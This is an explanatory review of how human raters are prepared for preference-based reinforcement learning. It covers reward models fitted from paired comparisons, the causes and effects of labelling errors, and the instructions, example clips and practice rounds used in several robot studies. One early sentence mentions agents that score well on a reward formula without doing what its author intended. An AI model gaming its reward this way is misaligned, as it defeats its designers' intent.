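# Training Human Raters for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: Instructions, Example Videos and Practice Rounds

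## How robots learn from comparisons, and what counts as a labelling error

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots and other software agents using people's judgements of their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and a programmer writes the formula for that reward beforehand. This formula is hard to write for many tasks. Most people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could define a good one with a formula over joint angles and speeds. Agents also often find ways to score well on a formula without doing what its author intended. Preference-based methods replace the formula with comparisons. A person, called the rater (or "teacher" or "labeller" in many papers), watches two short clips of the robot and says which is better. A program works out a reward function from many such answers, and the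 robot trains on that function.

Christiano and colleagues extended the method to deep neural networks in 2017. According to *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), they needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's experience. The robot learns everything about its goal from only a few hundred or a few thousand answers, so it matters a good deal whether the raters understood the question.

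### The learning loop

PEBBLE is an algorithm on which many later studies build, and its loop is typical.

1. The robot acts. At the start it has no idea of the task, so PEBBLE first rewards it simply for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this phase the early clips would show random twitching, which raters find hard to judge.
2. The program cuts the recorded behaviour into segments, often of about 50 time steps, and chooses pairs to show. It can choose at random, or it can keep several reward models and choose the pairs on which they disagree most.
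3. The rater watches each pair and gives a preference label: first, second or equal.
4. The program fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to all the labels so far.
5. The robot trains on the reward model's scores. PEBBLE also goes back and rescores all the robot's earlier experience.
6. After a set number of steps the program draws new pairs, which now include the robot's newer behaviour, and the loop returns to the rater.

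Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, ran ten such rounds, 20,000 training steps apart, with 100 labelled pairs in each. The rater's job changes over those rounds, from comparing two kinds of flailing to comparing what may be two decent walks that differ in some detail of the gait. Errors also affect later rounds, because a wrong label distorts the reward model, which changes the robot's behaviour and therefore what the next clips show.

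### From labels to rewards

The usual bridge from labels to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For two segments A and B it reads:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(Σₜ r̂(sₜᴬ, aₜᴬ)) / [exp(Σₜ r̂(sₜᴬ, aₜᴬ)) + exp(Σₜ r̂(sₜᴮ, aₜᴮ))]

P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that the rater prefers A. The symbol sₜ stands for the robot's state at time step t (its position, speed and so on), aₜ stands for its action, and the superscript marks the segment. The reward model r̂ gives each state-action pair a score, Σₜ adds up the scores over a segment to give its partial return, and exp is the exponential function. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two partial returns. If A's partial return is 2 higher than B's, P(A ≻ B) is about 88%, and if the two are equal, it is 50%.

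Fitting the reward model means adjusting r̂ until the cross-entropy loss is as small as possible:

L = −average over labelled pairs of [y(A) ln P(A ≻ B) + y(B) ln P(B ≻ A)]

The label sets y(A) and y(B) to 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 if the rater chose B, and one half each if the rater chose "equal". The natural logarithm, ln, makes the loss small when the model gave a high probability to the answer the rater chose.

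A wrong label also affects the model through this loss. When A leads by 2, a label for A gives a loss of 0.13 and barely changes the model. A label for B gives a loss of 2.13, and its gradient with respect to the difference between the two partial returns is about seven times as large, in the opposite direction. The loss is the same whether the rater chose B deliberately or by accident.

The formula also assumes that raters make mistakes mostly when the two segments are close, but a rater who has misread the goal will be confidently wrong about easy pairs. It further assumes that people judge segments by partial return. Another theory is that they judge by regret, which is how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

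### Wrong by what standard?

A labelling error is a label that conflicts with a reference, which can be a known reward function, an expert's labels, or the rater's own considered view. The error rate can change a lot depending on the reference.

The known reward function is a convenient standard for judging labels. Simulated tasks come with a handwritten reward, so a program can add it up over each segment and compute the "right" answer. A program that labels pairs this way in place of a person is called a scripted teacher. Most figures on label noise in robot tasks use this standard, but people sometimes have good reason to disagree with it. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's total reward shown above it as a tiebreaker. In some pairs, most of them still chose the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect.

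*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the reward function in 60% and 55% of pairs on two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The paper describes these labels as exceptionally noisy. But random guessing would contradict the reward function only about half the time, so carelessness does not easily explain the 60% figure. Unless the count treats ties as contradictions, it is more likely that the raters were judging something other than what the reward function measures.

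Expert labels can be used where no reward function exists, as with many real robots, but they are only useful to the extent that the expert and the user want the same thing. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked five students with no knowledge of robotics to label clips of a simulated one-legged robot, telling them only that the goal was a backflip. Nearly 40% of the students' labels disagreed with a reward function that experts had written for backflips. Some of that disagreement may reflect differences in taste rather than mistakes, and the experiment had no comparison group with fuller instructions.

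The third reference is the answer the same rater would give if they understood the task clearly, had enough time and took a second look. If the robot is meant to serve that rater, this standard matters most, and a preference for slow, careful movement is not an error. It is also the hardest standard to measure, because asking twice catches slips, but a rater who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again.

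Agreement between raters can be measured without a reference, but it does not measure labelling error. Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people label every pair of clips for a simulated two-legged walker that was learning to stand, walk or run. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Yet the policies (the robot's learned rules for choosing actions) fell behind over the same period. Late in training, the standing policy from human labels earned 61% as much reward as a policy trained on the true reward, against 96% for one trained on a scripted teacher's labels. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people struggle to steer the robot once both clips are close to the target. In a follow-up on the first round's labels, the 100 pairs with the highest agreement produced a worse walking policy than 100 random pairs (56% against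 87% of the true-reward policy's reward), although the 100 with the lowest agreement produced an even worse one.

A disagreement rate can also be mistaken for an error rate. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites realistic error rates of 5–38% and supports them with a 25% disagreement rate among labellers. If that is how often two raters differ, independent random errors of about 15% each would produce it. But raters who make the same mistake still agree, so the true error rate could be far higher.

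### Where errors come from

Labelling errors have different causes, and each step of rater preparation reduces some errors but does little about the rest. In the table, a comparison rule is an instruction that says which of two imperfect clips to prefer. An example video, which raters watch before they start labelling, shows success, failure or something in between. A practice round is a set of trial comparisons that do not count, and a control pair is a pair of clips for which the researcher already knows the correct answer.

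| Cause | What it looks like | Pattern across raters | Preparation aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misunderstood | The rater rewards speed when the task is to stand still | Shared, if the instructions invite it | Written instructions, example videos |
| Event not noticed | The rater misses a brief slip or a half-hidden object | Often shared, since the same details are hard for everyone to see | Example videos that point the event out, practice with feedback |
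| No rule for two poor clips | One robot falls, the other never moves | Mixed, as each rater invents a rule | A comparison rule |
| Slip with the interface | The rater presses left and means right | Random | A practice round on the real interface |
| Inattention | The rater clicks through | Mostly random | Control pairs |
| Pair too close to call | Two nearly identical walks | Mostly random | Instructions on when to answer "equal" |

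Raters who understand the goal perfectly can still mislabel clips if they misjudge the robot's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025; RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) analyses a choice between a risky move and a safe one. Whether the risky move is better depends on what the robot can do afterwards. A rater who overrates the robot's skill will prefer the risky clip, while one who underrates it will prefer the safe clip and so deny the robot a higher return. If all the raters have the same mistaken idea of what robots can do, they will all make the same error.

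Raters can miss events that are hard to see. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm playing football with the ball barely visible in the picture. The timing of an event also matters. The *B-Pref* benchmark (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes a scripted teacher that weights each time step at 0.9 of the one after it, to imitate people who remember the end of a clip best. Over 50 steps, the first step counts for less than 1% as much as the last, so an early stumble has almost no effect on which clip the teacher prefers.

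Preparing raters can help least when the two segments in a pair are very similar. *DAPPER* (2025) gave people a fixed target, so that each pair had a right answer, and they called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the difference was large enough. The natural remedy is to select pairs that are easier to judge. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by learning which segments people can tell apart and favouring those. With simulated teachers who declined to judge similar pairs, its success rate on a dial-turning task reached 77.5%, compared with 57.3% for the best rival method.

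The pairs that would teach the reward model most are often the ones it is least able to separate. In the *B-Pref* tests, choosing pairs the model was uncertain about drew more "equal" answers from the scripted teacher than choosing at random, but still produced better policies. On the hard four-legged walking task, a teacher that answered "equal" for close pairs was more useful than one that always named the winner. So an "equal" button does little harm, provided raters know what it is for.

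### Random errors and shared errors

Random errors differ from rater to rater and average out. Shared errors come from a common misunderstanding and stay.

Suppose five raters label the same pair, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three raters are right. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205, the probability that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410, and the probability that all five are right is 0.8⁵ = 0.328. Adding these gives about a 94% chance that the majority label is right.

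Suppose instead that all five raters misread the instructions in the same way, and the misreading gives the wrong answer on one pair in five. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but all five now choose the wrong answer on the same pairs. The majority vote is therefore also right only 80% of the time, and fifty raters with the same misreading would do no better. Anyone who checks quality by agreement would also mistake these unanimous votes for excellent data.

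Random errors also reduce the information in each label. For a two-way choice in which both answers are equally likely beforehand, a label with random error rate e carries 1 − H(e) bits of information, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. A label that is always correct carries one bit, and a label chosen by coin toss carries none. At 90% accuracy a label carries 0.531 bits, and at 80% it carries 0.278, so 48 labels at 90% accuracy carry about 25.5 bits, about the same as 92 labels at 80%. If preparation could raise raters' accuracy from 80% to 90%, it would add about as much information as nearly doubling the number of labels.

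That figure assumes ideal conditions, in which errors are equally likely on every pair and the learning method uses all the information in the labels. In some settings, enough data can make up for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the scaling trend from clean labels still held, though slightly less tightly. However, those errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which puts most of them on close pairs, and few robotics projects have 300,000 labels.

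### What wrong labels do to the learned policy

For several years researchers tested their methods mainly on scripted teachers that never erred. In 2021, *B-Pref* added imperfect ones. Besides the short-memory teacher, it has one that skips pairs in which both clips are poor, one that calls close pairs equal, one that chooses randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, and one that flips 10% of its answers. PEBBLE and an older method coped well with skipping and ties, but both often did poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers. Later papers regularly cite the result for the 10% teacher as the reason for working on noise.

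Cheng and colleagues measured the damage from higher error rates by flipping labels at random while keeping the number of labels fixed, and compared PEBBLE with their own method, RIME. RIME uses the reward model to estimate how probable each label is. It trains on the plausible labels, sets aside the doubtful ones, and reverses any label to which the model gives a probability below one in a thousand.

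| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press, 10,000 (success, %) | PEBBLE | 93.1 | 21.6 | 17.8 |
| | RIME | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 |
| Walking, 500 (return, maximum about 1,000) | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |

These are averages over five runs that varied widely, but the fall from 93% to 22% on the button task is large. Small errors grow partly because the robot plans ahead. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by δ per step on average, the robot's estimate of long-run value can be off by as much as δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor on future reward. At the usual γ of 0.99, this limit is 100 times δ.

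More labels help up to a point. When 30% of labels were wrong, doubling their number raised RIME's success rate on the button task from 38.8% to 80%, but PEBBLE's only from 17.8% to 22%. The gains shrink when 40% are wrong. Measured in bits, 10,000 labels at 60% accuracy hold slightly more information than 1,000 at 80%. In practice, more labels are a poorer substitute for accuracy than this suggests. On the walking task, RIME scored 555 with the larger set and 894 with the smaller, more accurate one.

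Newer methods tolerate more labelling errors. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models, each of which passes the 60% of labels that best fit its own predictions to another of the three. With one to three expert demonstrations added, it reaches success rates of up to 90% with 40% of labels wrong. Rajaram and colleagues drop the pairwise formula. Their method learns what the preferred clips have in common and scores new behaviour by how closely it resembles them. Its performance held steady as errors rose from 0 to 20%, while that of individual rival methods fell by up to 73% on some datasets. At 40% errors, every method performed worse.

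Nearly all of this work flips labels at random, which makes the errors easier to filter out. Li and colleagues tested errors that follow a pattern. On a simulated running task with 30% of labels wrong, RIME scored 473 when the errors were random and 182 when they fell on the pairs about which the reward model was least sure. Across the patterns they tried on that task, RIME came first among four methods only 6% of the time, even though the other three don't try to remove noise. Some patterned errors do less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, random errors in 46% of labels ruined the policy. A small vision-language model standing in for the rater mislabelled the same share of pairs, but its labels still trained a fairly good policy because most of its mistakes fell on nearly identical pictures.

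A filter of this kind can only remove labels that are inconsistent with the others. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) simulates four experts, one of whom always gives the reversed answer. On a door-opening task, PEBBLE's performance dropped sharply, while a method that learns how much to trust each expert kept its success rate high. That method worked because the other three experts were reliable. If all four had misread the instructions in the same way, their labels would have been consistent and the robot would have learned the wrong task.

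## A complete preparation session, and how common such sessions are

Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a preparation session for raters of robot clips, from the consent form to the final survey. It includes nearly every kind of preparation introduced so far, apart from control pairs. The paper's subject is a new algorithm, SDP (Sub-optimal Data Pre-training), rather than preparation. The paper tests whether SDP learns more than PEBBLE from the same number of human labels.

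### The session, step by step

The study took place in person and used two simulated tasks. In Pendulum-swingup, the program controls the twisting force on a pole and has to swing it upright and balance it. In Cartpole-swingup, the pole is attached to a cart, and the program can only move the cart left and right. Each participant went through these steps:

1. **Consent.** The participant read and signed a consent form.
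2. **The goal.** The participant and the researcher read the instructions together. These stated the objective and asked the participant to choose the clip that met it better, or "equal" if the two looked identical. The pendulum instructions added that the direction of the swing did not matter.
3. **Advice.** A further set of instructions described good and bad behaviour, including which clip to prefer when neither succeeds. Muslimani and Taylor took this idea from Christiano and colleagues.
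4. **Examples.** The participant watched clips of success and failure.
5. **Questions.** The participant could ask the researcher about the objective.
6. **Practice.** The participant did a practice round to get used to the interface.
7. **Labelling.** The participant watched two clips of about two seconds each, one after the other, replayed either as often as they liked, and pressed a key to answer.

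Afterwards the participants filled in a survey about their age, ethnicity, education and field.

A session took 1 to 1.5 hours. Each participant labelled one run of SDP and one of PEBBLE, with 40 labels per run on the pendulum and 48 on the cart-pole. Watching every clip once takes only five to seven minutes. Participants spent the rest of the session on preparation, replays, decisions and presumably waiting for the robot to train between rounds. With so few labels, a few mistakes matter, since five wrong answers out of 48 is an error rate of about 10%.

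A researcher in the room can answer questions that the written instructions did not cover. But if the researcher explains the goal slightly wrongly, participants may all make the same errors. No step tested whether the participants had understood, so someone who misread the goal and had no questions could have labeled every pair based on that misreading.

### What the study found

SDP relies on random behaviour usually being bad. Before labelling begins, the program records the robot acting at random, gives every recorded step the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on this data. The robot then trains briefly so that the first clips show new behaviour, and the usual loop of labelling and training begins.

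Sixteen people took part. Muslimani and Taylor began with the pendulum, found it very simple, and added the cart-pole as a harder task. Seven people labelled the pendulum and 12 the cart-pole, including three who did both. On each task, SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on final return, area under the learning curve (which is also higher when the agent learns faster), or both.

On the cart-pole, SDP did about as well with human labels as with labels from a scripted teacher. With 48 scripted labels, SDP reached an average return of 534, compared with 226 for PEBBLE. With human labels, SDP averaged 614 for participants with a computer science background and 649 for the others. The human runs used fewer training steps and a larger network, so the higher returns do not show that people were better teachers than the script, but nothing in the results suggests they were worse.

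Metcalf and colleagues had less success with human labels, which produced a much worse standing policy than scripted ones. The difference between the two studies may not be due to careful preparation, because a pole on a cart is much easier to judge than a two-legged walker, and the studies also differed in their raters and the number of labels.

Muslimani and Taylor found no significant difference in SDP's performance by gender, age, education or computer science background, which they call encouraging for use by non-experts. I would give this result little weight because the groups are tiny. Twelve of the 16 participants had expertise in AI or machine learning, one in another area of computer science, and three in other fields. On the pendulum, SDP's final return averaged 642 with labels from the computer scientists and 328 with labels from the others. The gap is large, but with so few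 people it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

One of the reported p-values also looks wrong. On the cart-pole, the area under the learning curve averaged 11,045 for participants with a degree and 6,248 for those with a high school diploma, yet the p-value is 0.794. It probably comes from a one-sided test in the wrong direction. On the pendulum, the education groups and the computer science groups have almost identical averages, but their p-values are 0.742 and 0.258, which add up to 1, as they would if similar data were tested in opposite directions. Reversing the cart-pole test would give about 0.21, which is still not significant but is much weaker evidence that education makes no difference.

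### Why the study cannot isolate the preparation

Every participant received the same session and labelled for both algorithms. (The paper calls this design "between-subjects", but the usual name is within-subjects.) This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, because a participant who misunderstood the task would affect both. But because everyone had the same preparation, SDP's advantage over PEBBLE doesn't show whether the session reduced labelling errors.

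A further obstacle is that Muslimani and Taylor measure how well the trained policies performed, which depends on the algorithm and on luck in training as well as on the labels. SDP may also hide some of the benefit of preparation, because its reward model has already learned that random flailing is bad and may therefore depend less on raters who know how to rank two poor clips.

Measuring the full session's effect on labeling errors would take a different experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to the full session or to a bare statement of the goal, have both groups label the same pairs, and check the labels against the same reference. If the full session produced fewer errors, researchers would need more groups to find out whether the advice, the example clips or the practice round made the difference.

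### How often outsiders label the clips

Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024, leaving out preprints, purely theoretical work and anything on language models. Fewer than half tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Of those that did, 41% included non-experts, and none gave enough information about who the participants were.

Their list shows 22 papers with outside participants, so the 41% is nine papers, or one in five of the whole sample. Among the 18 papers with a listed number of participants, the median is 19.

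The list contains two mistakes. One paper appears twice, once with outside participants and once without, and the backflip study is listed as having none, although it had five students. Correcting both gives 23 of 44 papers, slightly more than half. The sample is also not random, because the papers came from keyword searches and citations of well-known work.

### What other robot studies do

The survey covers who labelled the clips but not how they prepared, and for that one has to look at individual studies.

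When authors label the clips themselves, they already know the task and need little preparation. *STAIR* (2025) used 20 labels per task, which its authors gave on one-second clips. In a separate experiment, they judged whether two clips showed the same stage of a task, and they shuffled the questions so they could not tell which algorithm had produced each question. Mu and colleagues also labelled their own clips, but still wrote out the purpose of each task and how to judge it. Labels like these can show that an algorithm works with a well-informed rater, but they give little idea of how many mistakes a newcomer would make.

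Some researchers recruit other specialists. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) used 752 labels from 29 people on an institutional mailing list, most of them experts in computer science or robotics. One acquaintance of the researchers, with no such background, gave another 327. The participants in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used reinforcement learning in their daily work. The researchers gave them a measure to judge by and a tiebreaker, and let them try out the environments and tools before two labelling sessions of 21 minutes each.

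Studies with a wider range of participants vary widely in how much practice they offer. The non-experts in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) could take mock tests beforehand if they asked, but people who have misunderstood a task may not realise they need one. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor's *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) made practice part of the session and let participants practise for as long as they wanted. Its participants rated single clips instead of comparing pairs.

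The instructions vary too. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) gave participants four objectives and showed them three robot movements selected using the true reward, followed by ten comparisons per task. For *CRED* (2026), the researchers wrote instructions that defined a true reward function, telling participants, for example, that the robot could cross grass but might use more energy doing so. A few results on a tabletop task were outliers, and the researchers suggest that some participants may not have followed the instructions. Each participant made only six comparisons per task, so one misreading could greatly affect that participant's results.

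*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes the most intensive training in this group, though its participants taught a robot individual features of a task instead of comparing clips. They received a manual and an instruction video, then practised for ten minutes while the researchers explained what had gone right and wrong.

The table puts these studies side by side. A dash means unknown, not absent.

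| Study | Raters | Instructions | Examples | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslimani and Taylor | 16 participants, 13 with a computing background | Goal and advice on comparing | Clips of success and failure | One round |
| *Residual Reward Models* | Five volunteers | Task description, request to avoid ties | None mentioned, though each clip's total reward was on screen | Short round |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Study participants | Written instructions | — | As long as each person wanted |
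| Merker and colleagues | Study participants | Four objectives | Three movements selected using the true reward | — |
| *CRED* | Study participants | Instructions that define a true reward | — | — |
| *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | People who use reinforcement learning at work | A measure and a tiebreaker | — | Free trial of the tools |
| *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* | Non-experts, plus one author as the expert | — | — | On request |
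| *STAIR* | The authors | Choose the clip that better meets the objective | — | — |
| Mu and colleagues | The authors | Written task prompts | — | — |
| *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* | Study participants, teaching features | Manual and video | A picture of the feature across 10,000 robot states | Ten minutes, with feedback |

Most of these studies gave raters some statement of the goal. Practice ranged from free play with the tools to coaching by a researcher, and these forms probably prevent different mistakes. Free play should reduce mistakes in using the interface, but it won't necessarily correct a misunderstanding of the goal.

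Some accounts leave out the preparation. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports the results of a pilot study but not the instructions given to raters. Six people each compared 100 random pairs to teach a simulated agent to reach a location in a maze and to circle counter-clockwise. All six managed to teach the circling motion, so a goal this simple may not need much preparation.

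How much preparation raters should get also depends on whether they are judging by their own preferences or by someone else's standard. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), participants read about the study, gave their consent and filled in a questionnaire. They then compared the same 25 pairs of robot routes in each of three interfaces. The researchers wanted to know how the participants themselves would like a robot to move. Participants in such a study still need to understand the interface and what the clips show, but teaching them which route is better would distort the preferences the study is meant to measure.

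Of the studies in the table, the one by Merker and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of instructions. They varied whether each comparison came with an explanation that told the participant which features of the movement the robot was uncertain about and asked them to focus on those. The explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more when the robot also chose questions that targeted the same features. This is evidence that telling raters what to focus on can help, but participants received the guidance during labelling, so the study doesn't show how much a session beforehand would help.

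## Written instructions: the goal and the rules for comparing

Written instructions can state the goal and give rules for comparing pairs that the goal alone doesn't decide. In some studies, the instructions state only the goal.

### Where the practice comes from

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote instructions for *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that several later studies copied or adapted. One of the researchers labelled two of the tasks, and contractors unfamiliar with the simulated robots and the algorithm labelled the rest. The contractors compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips per task. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

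Christiano and colleagues asked the contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only events they actually saw. They then added a short guide for each robot:

| Robot | What matters first | If the clips are tied on that |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | Its centre moves right. Moving left is worse than staying put | The higher centre wins |
| Walker (two legs) | Its centre moves right | The higher centre wins |
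| Ant (four legs) | It stands upright or, failing that, holds its centre as high as possible | The one moving right faster wins |
| Cheetah | It moves right as fast as possible | No rule |
| Reacher (an arm) | The green dot on the arm stays close to a red dot | No rule |

The guide also specified which joint counts as the centre, since a rater who watched the hopper's foot instead might choose the other clip.

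For the reacher task, Christiano and colleagues also told raters that being near the target for a while and then far away is worse than staying at a middle distance throughout. Few people would think to mention this, but it can change which clip a rater should prefer. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. The clips tie if the penalty is the distance, but if it is the square of the distance, the first arm's average penalty is 2 and the second's is 1, so the second clip is better.

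Christiano and colleagues also asked raters to judge only what they could see. They removed the tasks' standard penalty for large torques (twisting forces at the joints) because torques don't show up on video. But later, both *Preference Transformer* (2023) and *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, asked raters to favour robots that travel far "while minimizing energy costs". A rater can only guess at energy use from how jerky the movement looks.

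The same contractors' guide covered Atari games. It marked some events as "good" and others as "very bad", so raters knew that losing a ship outweighs shooting one down. If a clip began just after the player had died, raters were to treat it as average play.

On most robot tasks, robots learned from human labels as well as from scripted ones or somewhat less well, at worst half as efficiently. On the ant task, they learned significantly better from human labels. Christiano and colleagues think this was because raters were told to prefer an upright robot, which rewarded a useful intermediate step. The task's own reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less. The result comes from a single run with human labels, so it is only a hint that a comparison rule can change how fast a robot learns even when the goal stays the same.

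### What a crowd did with written descriptions

Metcalf and colleagues gave such instructions to a far larger group of 2,033 people in 46 countries, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform and paid per pair. Fifty people labelled each pair, and each person labelled 138 pairs on average. A description of success appeared above the two clips, along with a reminder to judge only what the clips showed. Metcalf and colleagues reused the walking text from Christiano and colleagues and wrote similar texts for standing and running. They describe no example clips or practice round.

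Raters could choose the first clip, the second clip, "equal" or "cannot tell". Metcalf and colleagues used the majority answer as the label and dropped any pair for which the majority answered "cannot tell".

The first round allows an unusually clean comparison because the robot had not yet trained on any task. The crowd judged the same 200 pairs three times, once each for standing, walking and running. Metcalf and colleagues dropped 27 pairs and compared the remaining labels with those of a scripted teacher. They also trained policies on both sets of labels. Each score below is the reward a policy earned as a share of what a policy trained on the true reward earned over the same stretch of training.

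| Task | First-round labels matching the script | Score after the first round: human labels | Scripted labels | Score after the last round: human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first column measures agreement with the scripted teacher, not accuracy. The scripted teacher never called a tie, so every pair that the crowd called equal counts as a mismatch. Metcalf and colleagues think those ties are why the human labels did better at this stage. When two robots are flailing in much the same way, the script still picks a winner based on a tiny difference in reward, and the reward model learns from that difference.

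The early advantage is also smaller than it looks in the table. A score of 1.01 for running means only that the robot did about as well as one trained on the true reward for the same short time, and neither did very well. In the full training runs, human and scripted labels gave almost identical results up to the last round of labelling: 0.59 against 0.60 for standing, 0.56 against 0.54 for walking and 0.40 against 0.42 for running.

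After that the human-trained policies fell behind, even though agreement between raters (measured by Fleiss' kappa) had risen from about 0.1 to 0.45. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of steering a robot that is already close to the target. But raters who couldn't see the difference between two good clips would probably disagree or answer "equal". On the standing task, they agreed about most of the late pairs, yet the policy fell further behind than on any other task. This looks more like a shared error, perhaps because the raters' idea of good standing differed from the one in the reward function.

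The walking policy is a clearer case of instructions leaving something out. In the pictures Metcalf and colleagues published, the robot that learned to "walk" has both feet off the ground at once, so it is running. They could not tell whether the "running" robot ever left the ground, and they note that the two policies may have swapped gaits. The instructions they borrowed were to favor movement to the right and then height. There was no rule about keeping a foot on the ground, so a rater who preferred a fast runner to a slow walker was following the instructions correctly.

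Metcalf and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions and had no comparison group with more preparation, so their results can't show whether one more sentence about feet, a few example clips or some practice would have narrowed the gap.

### Why the goal doesn't rank two failures

Raters can use a goal statement to tell success from failure, but early in training hardly any attempts succeed. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robot comparisons from an untrained policy, so with 700 labels, about 175 comparisons were between robots that twitched or fell over.

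To get started, the robot needs raters to rank failures. If they answered "equal" to all of these comparisons because both robots failed, the reward model would fit the labels best by giving all the failures the same score, and the robot would have no way to learn which failure is closer to success.

People rank failures differently from one another when nobody tells them how. Suppose the goal is a backflip, and one robot topples onto its back while another hops on the spot. One rater might prefer the first because it rotated backwards, while another might prefer the second because it left the ground and landed safely. The students in Cheng and colleagues' study knew only that the goal was a backflip, so they had to decide for themselves how to rank such attempts.

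Even researchers disagree about which behavior should count most. Under the walker rules in the contractors' guide, a two-legged robot that tumbles quickly to the right beats one that stands still, because movement comes first. *S-EPOA* (2024), a study of clips that are hard to tell apart, puts standing upright first in its rules for a running walker, so the robot that stands still wins. Both sets of rules are reasonable, but a dataset that mixes them would contain opposite labels for the same kind of pair. Researchers risk the same inconsistency when they leave each rater to invent a rule.

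*Uni-RLHF* has some of the most detailed rules for failures. Its crowd raters, who labelled 2,000 pairs per robot dataset, had separate rules for three situations:

- If both robots move normally, the one that travels further wins.
- If only one moves normally, it wins even if the other travels further.
- If both are falling or moving abnormally, the winner is the one that keeps a normal posture for longer or travels further.

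The word "or" in the last rule leaves the choice unclear when one robot stays up longer but the other travels further. For self-driving cars on a straight road, *Uni-RLHF* instead ranked the criteria. Reaching the end and avoiding crashes came first, then any speed difference above 3 metres per second, then staying in the target lane. Raters could answer "equal" if the cars matched on lane and their speeds differed by less than 0.2 metres per second. But if both cars stay in the lane and one drives 1 metre per second faster, no rule applies.

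The crowd labels still worked well for driving. Policies trained on them succeeded in 71% of drives on average, compared with 70% for a reward function the researchers designed by hand. On simulated walking, hopping and running, the results depended on the learning method. With one algorithm, crowd labels and scripted labels scored almost the same (73.3 and 73.7). With another, crowd labels scored 51.9 and scripted labels 74.8 when the reward model was a simple network, but 71.8 and 63.3 when it was a transformer. These raters also saw examples labelled and explained by an expert, so the scores don't measure the effect of the written rules alone.

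### The pole rules, applied to four pairs

Muslimani and Taylor wrote rules short enough to check one by one. For the cart-pole task, the advice came down to three rules:

- **Height.** Prefer the clip in which the pole swings higher, even if neither robot is doing well. Muslimani and Taylor called this the first priority, because the pole has to build up momentum.
- **Spinning.** A pole that whirls round in full circles is usually worse than one that barely moves.
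- **Falling.** A pole that balances and then falls is better than one that barely moves.

Raters of the simpler pendulum got only the height and spinning rules.

Each rule probably prevents a particular mistake. Without the height rule, a rater might call any two unbalanced poles equal. Without the falling rule, a rater might penalize a dramatic fall and so teach the robot to keep still rather than try to balance the pole. Without the spinning rule, a robot rewarded for height alone might keep spinning the pole and never learn to balance it, because a pole turning at a steady speed spends half its time above the pivot.

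Here are four invented pairs for the cart-pole task:

| Pair | Clip A | Clip B | What the rules imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pole swings 20 degrees away from hanging straight down | The pole swings 60 degrees | B, by height |
| 2 | The pole stands upright for half a second, then falls | The pole hangs almost still | A, by height and by falling |
| 3 | The pole whirls in full circles | The pole stands upright for half a second, then falls | B, but only by combining rules |
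| 4 | The pole whirls in full circles | The pole hangs almost still | A by height, B by spinning |

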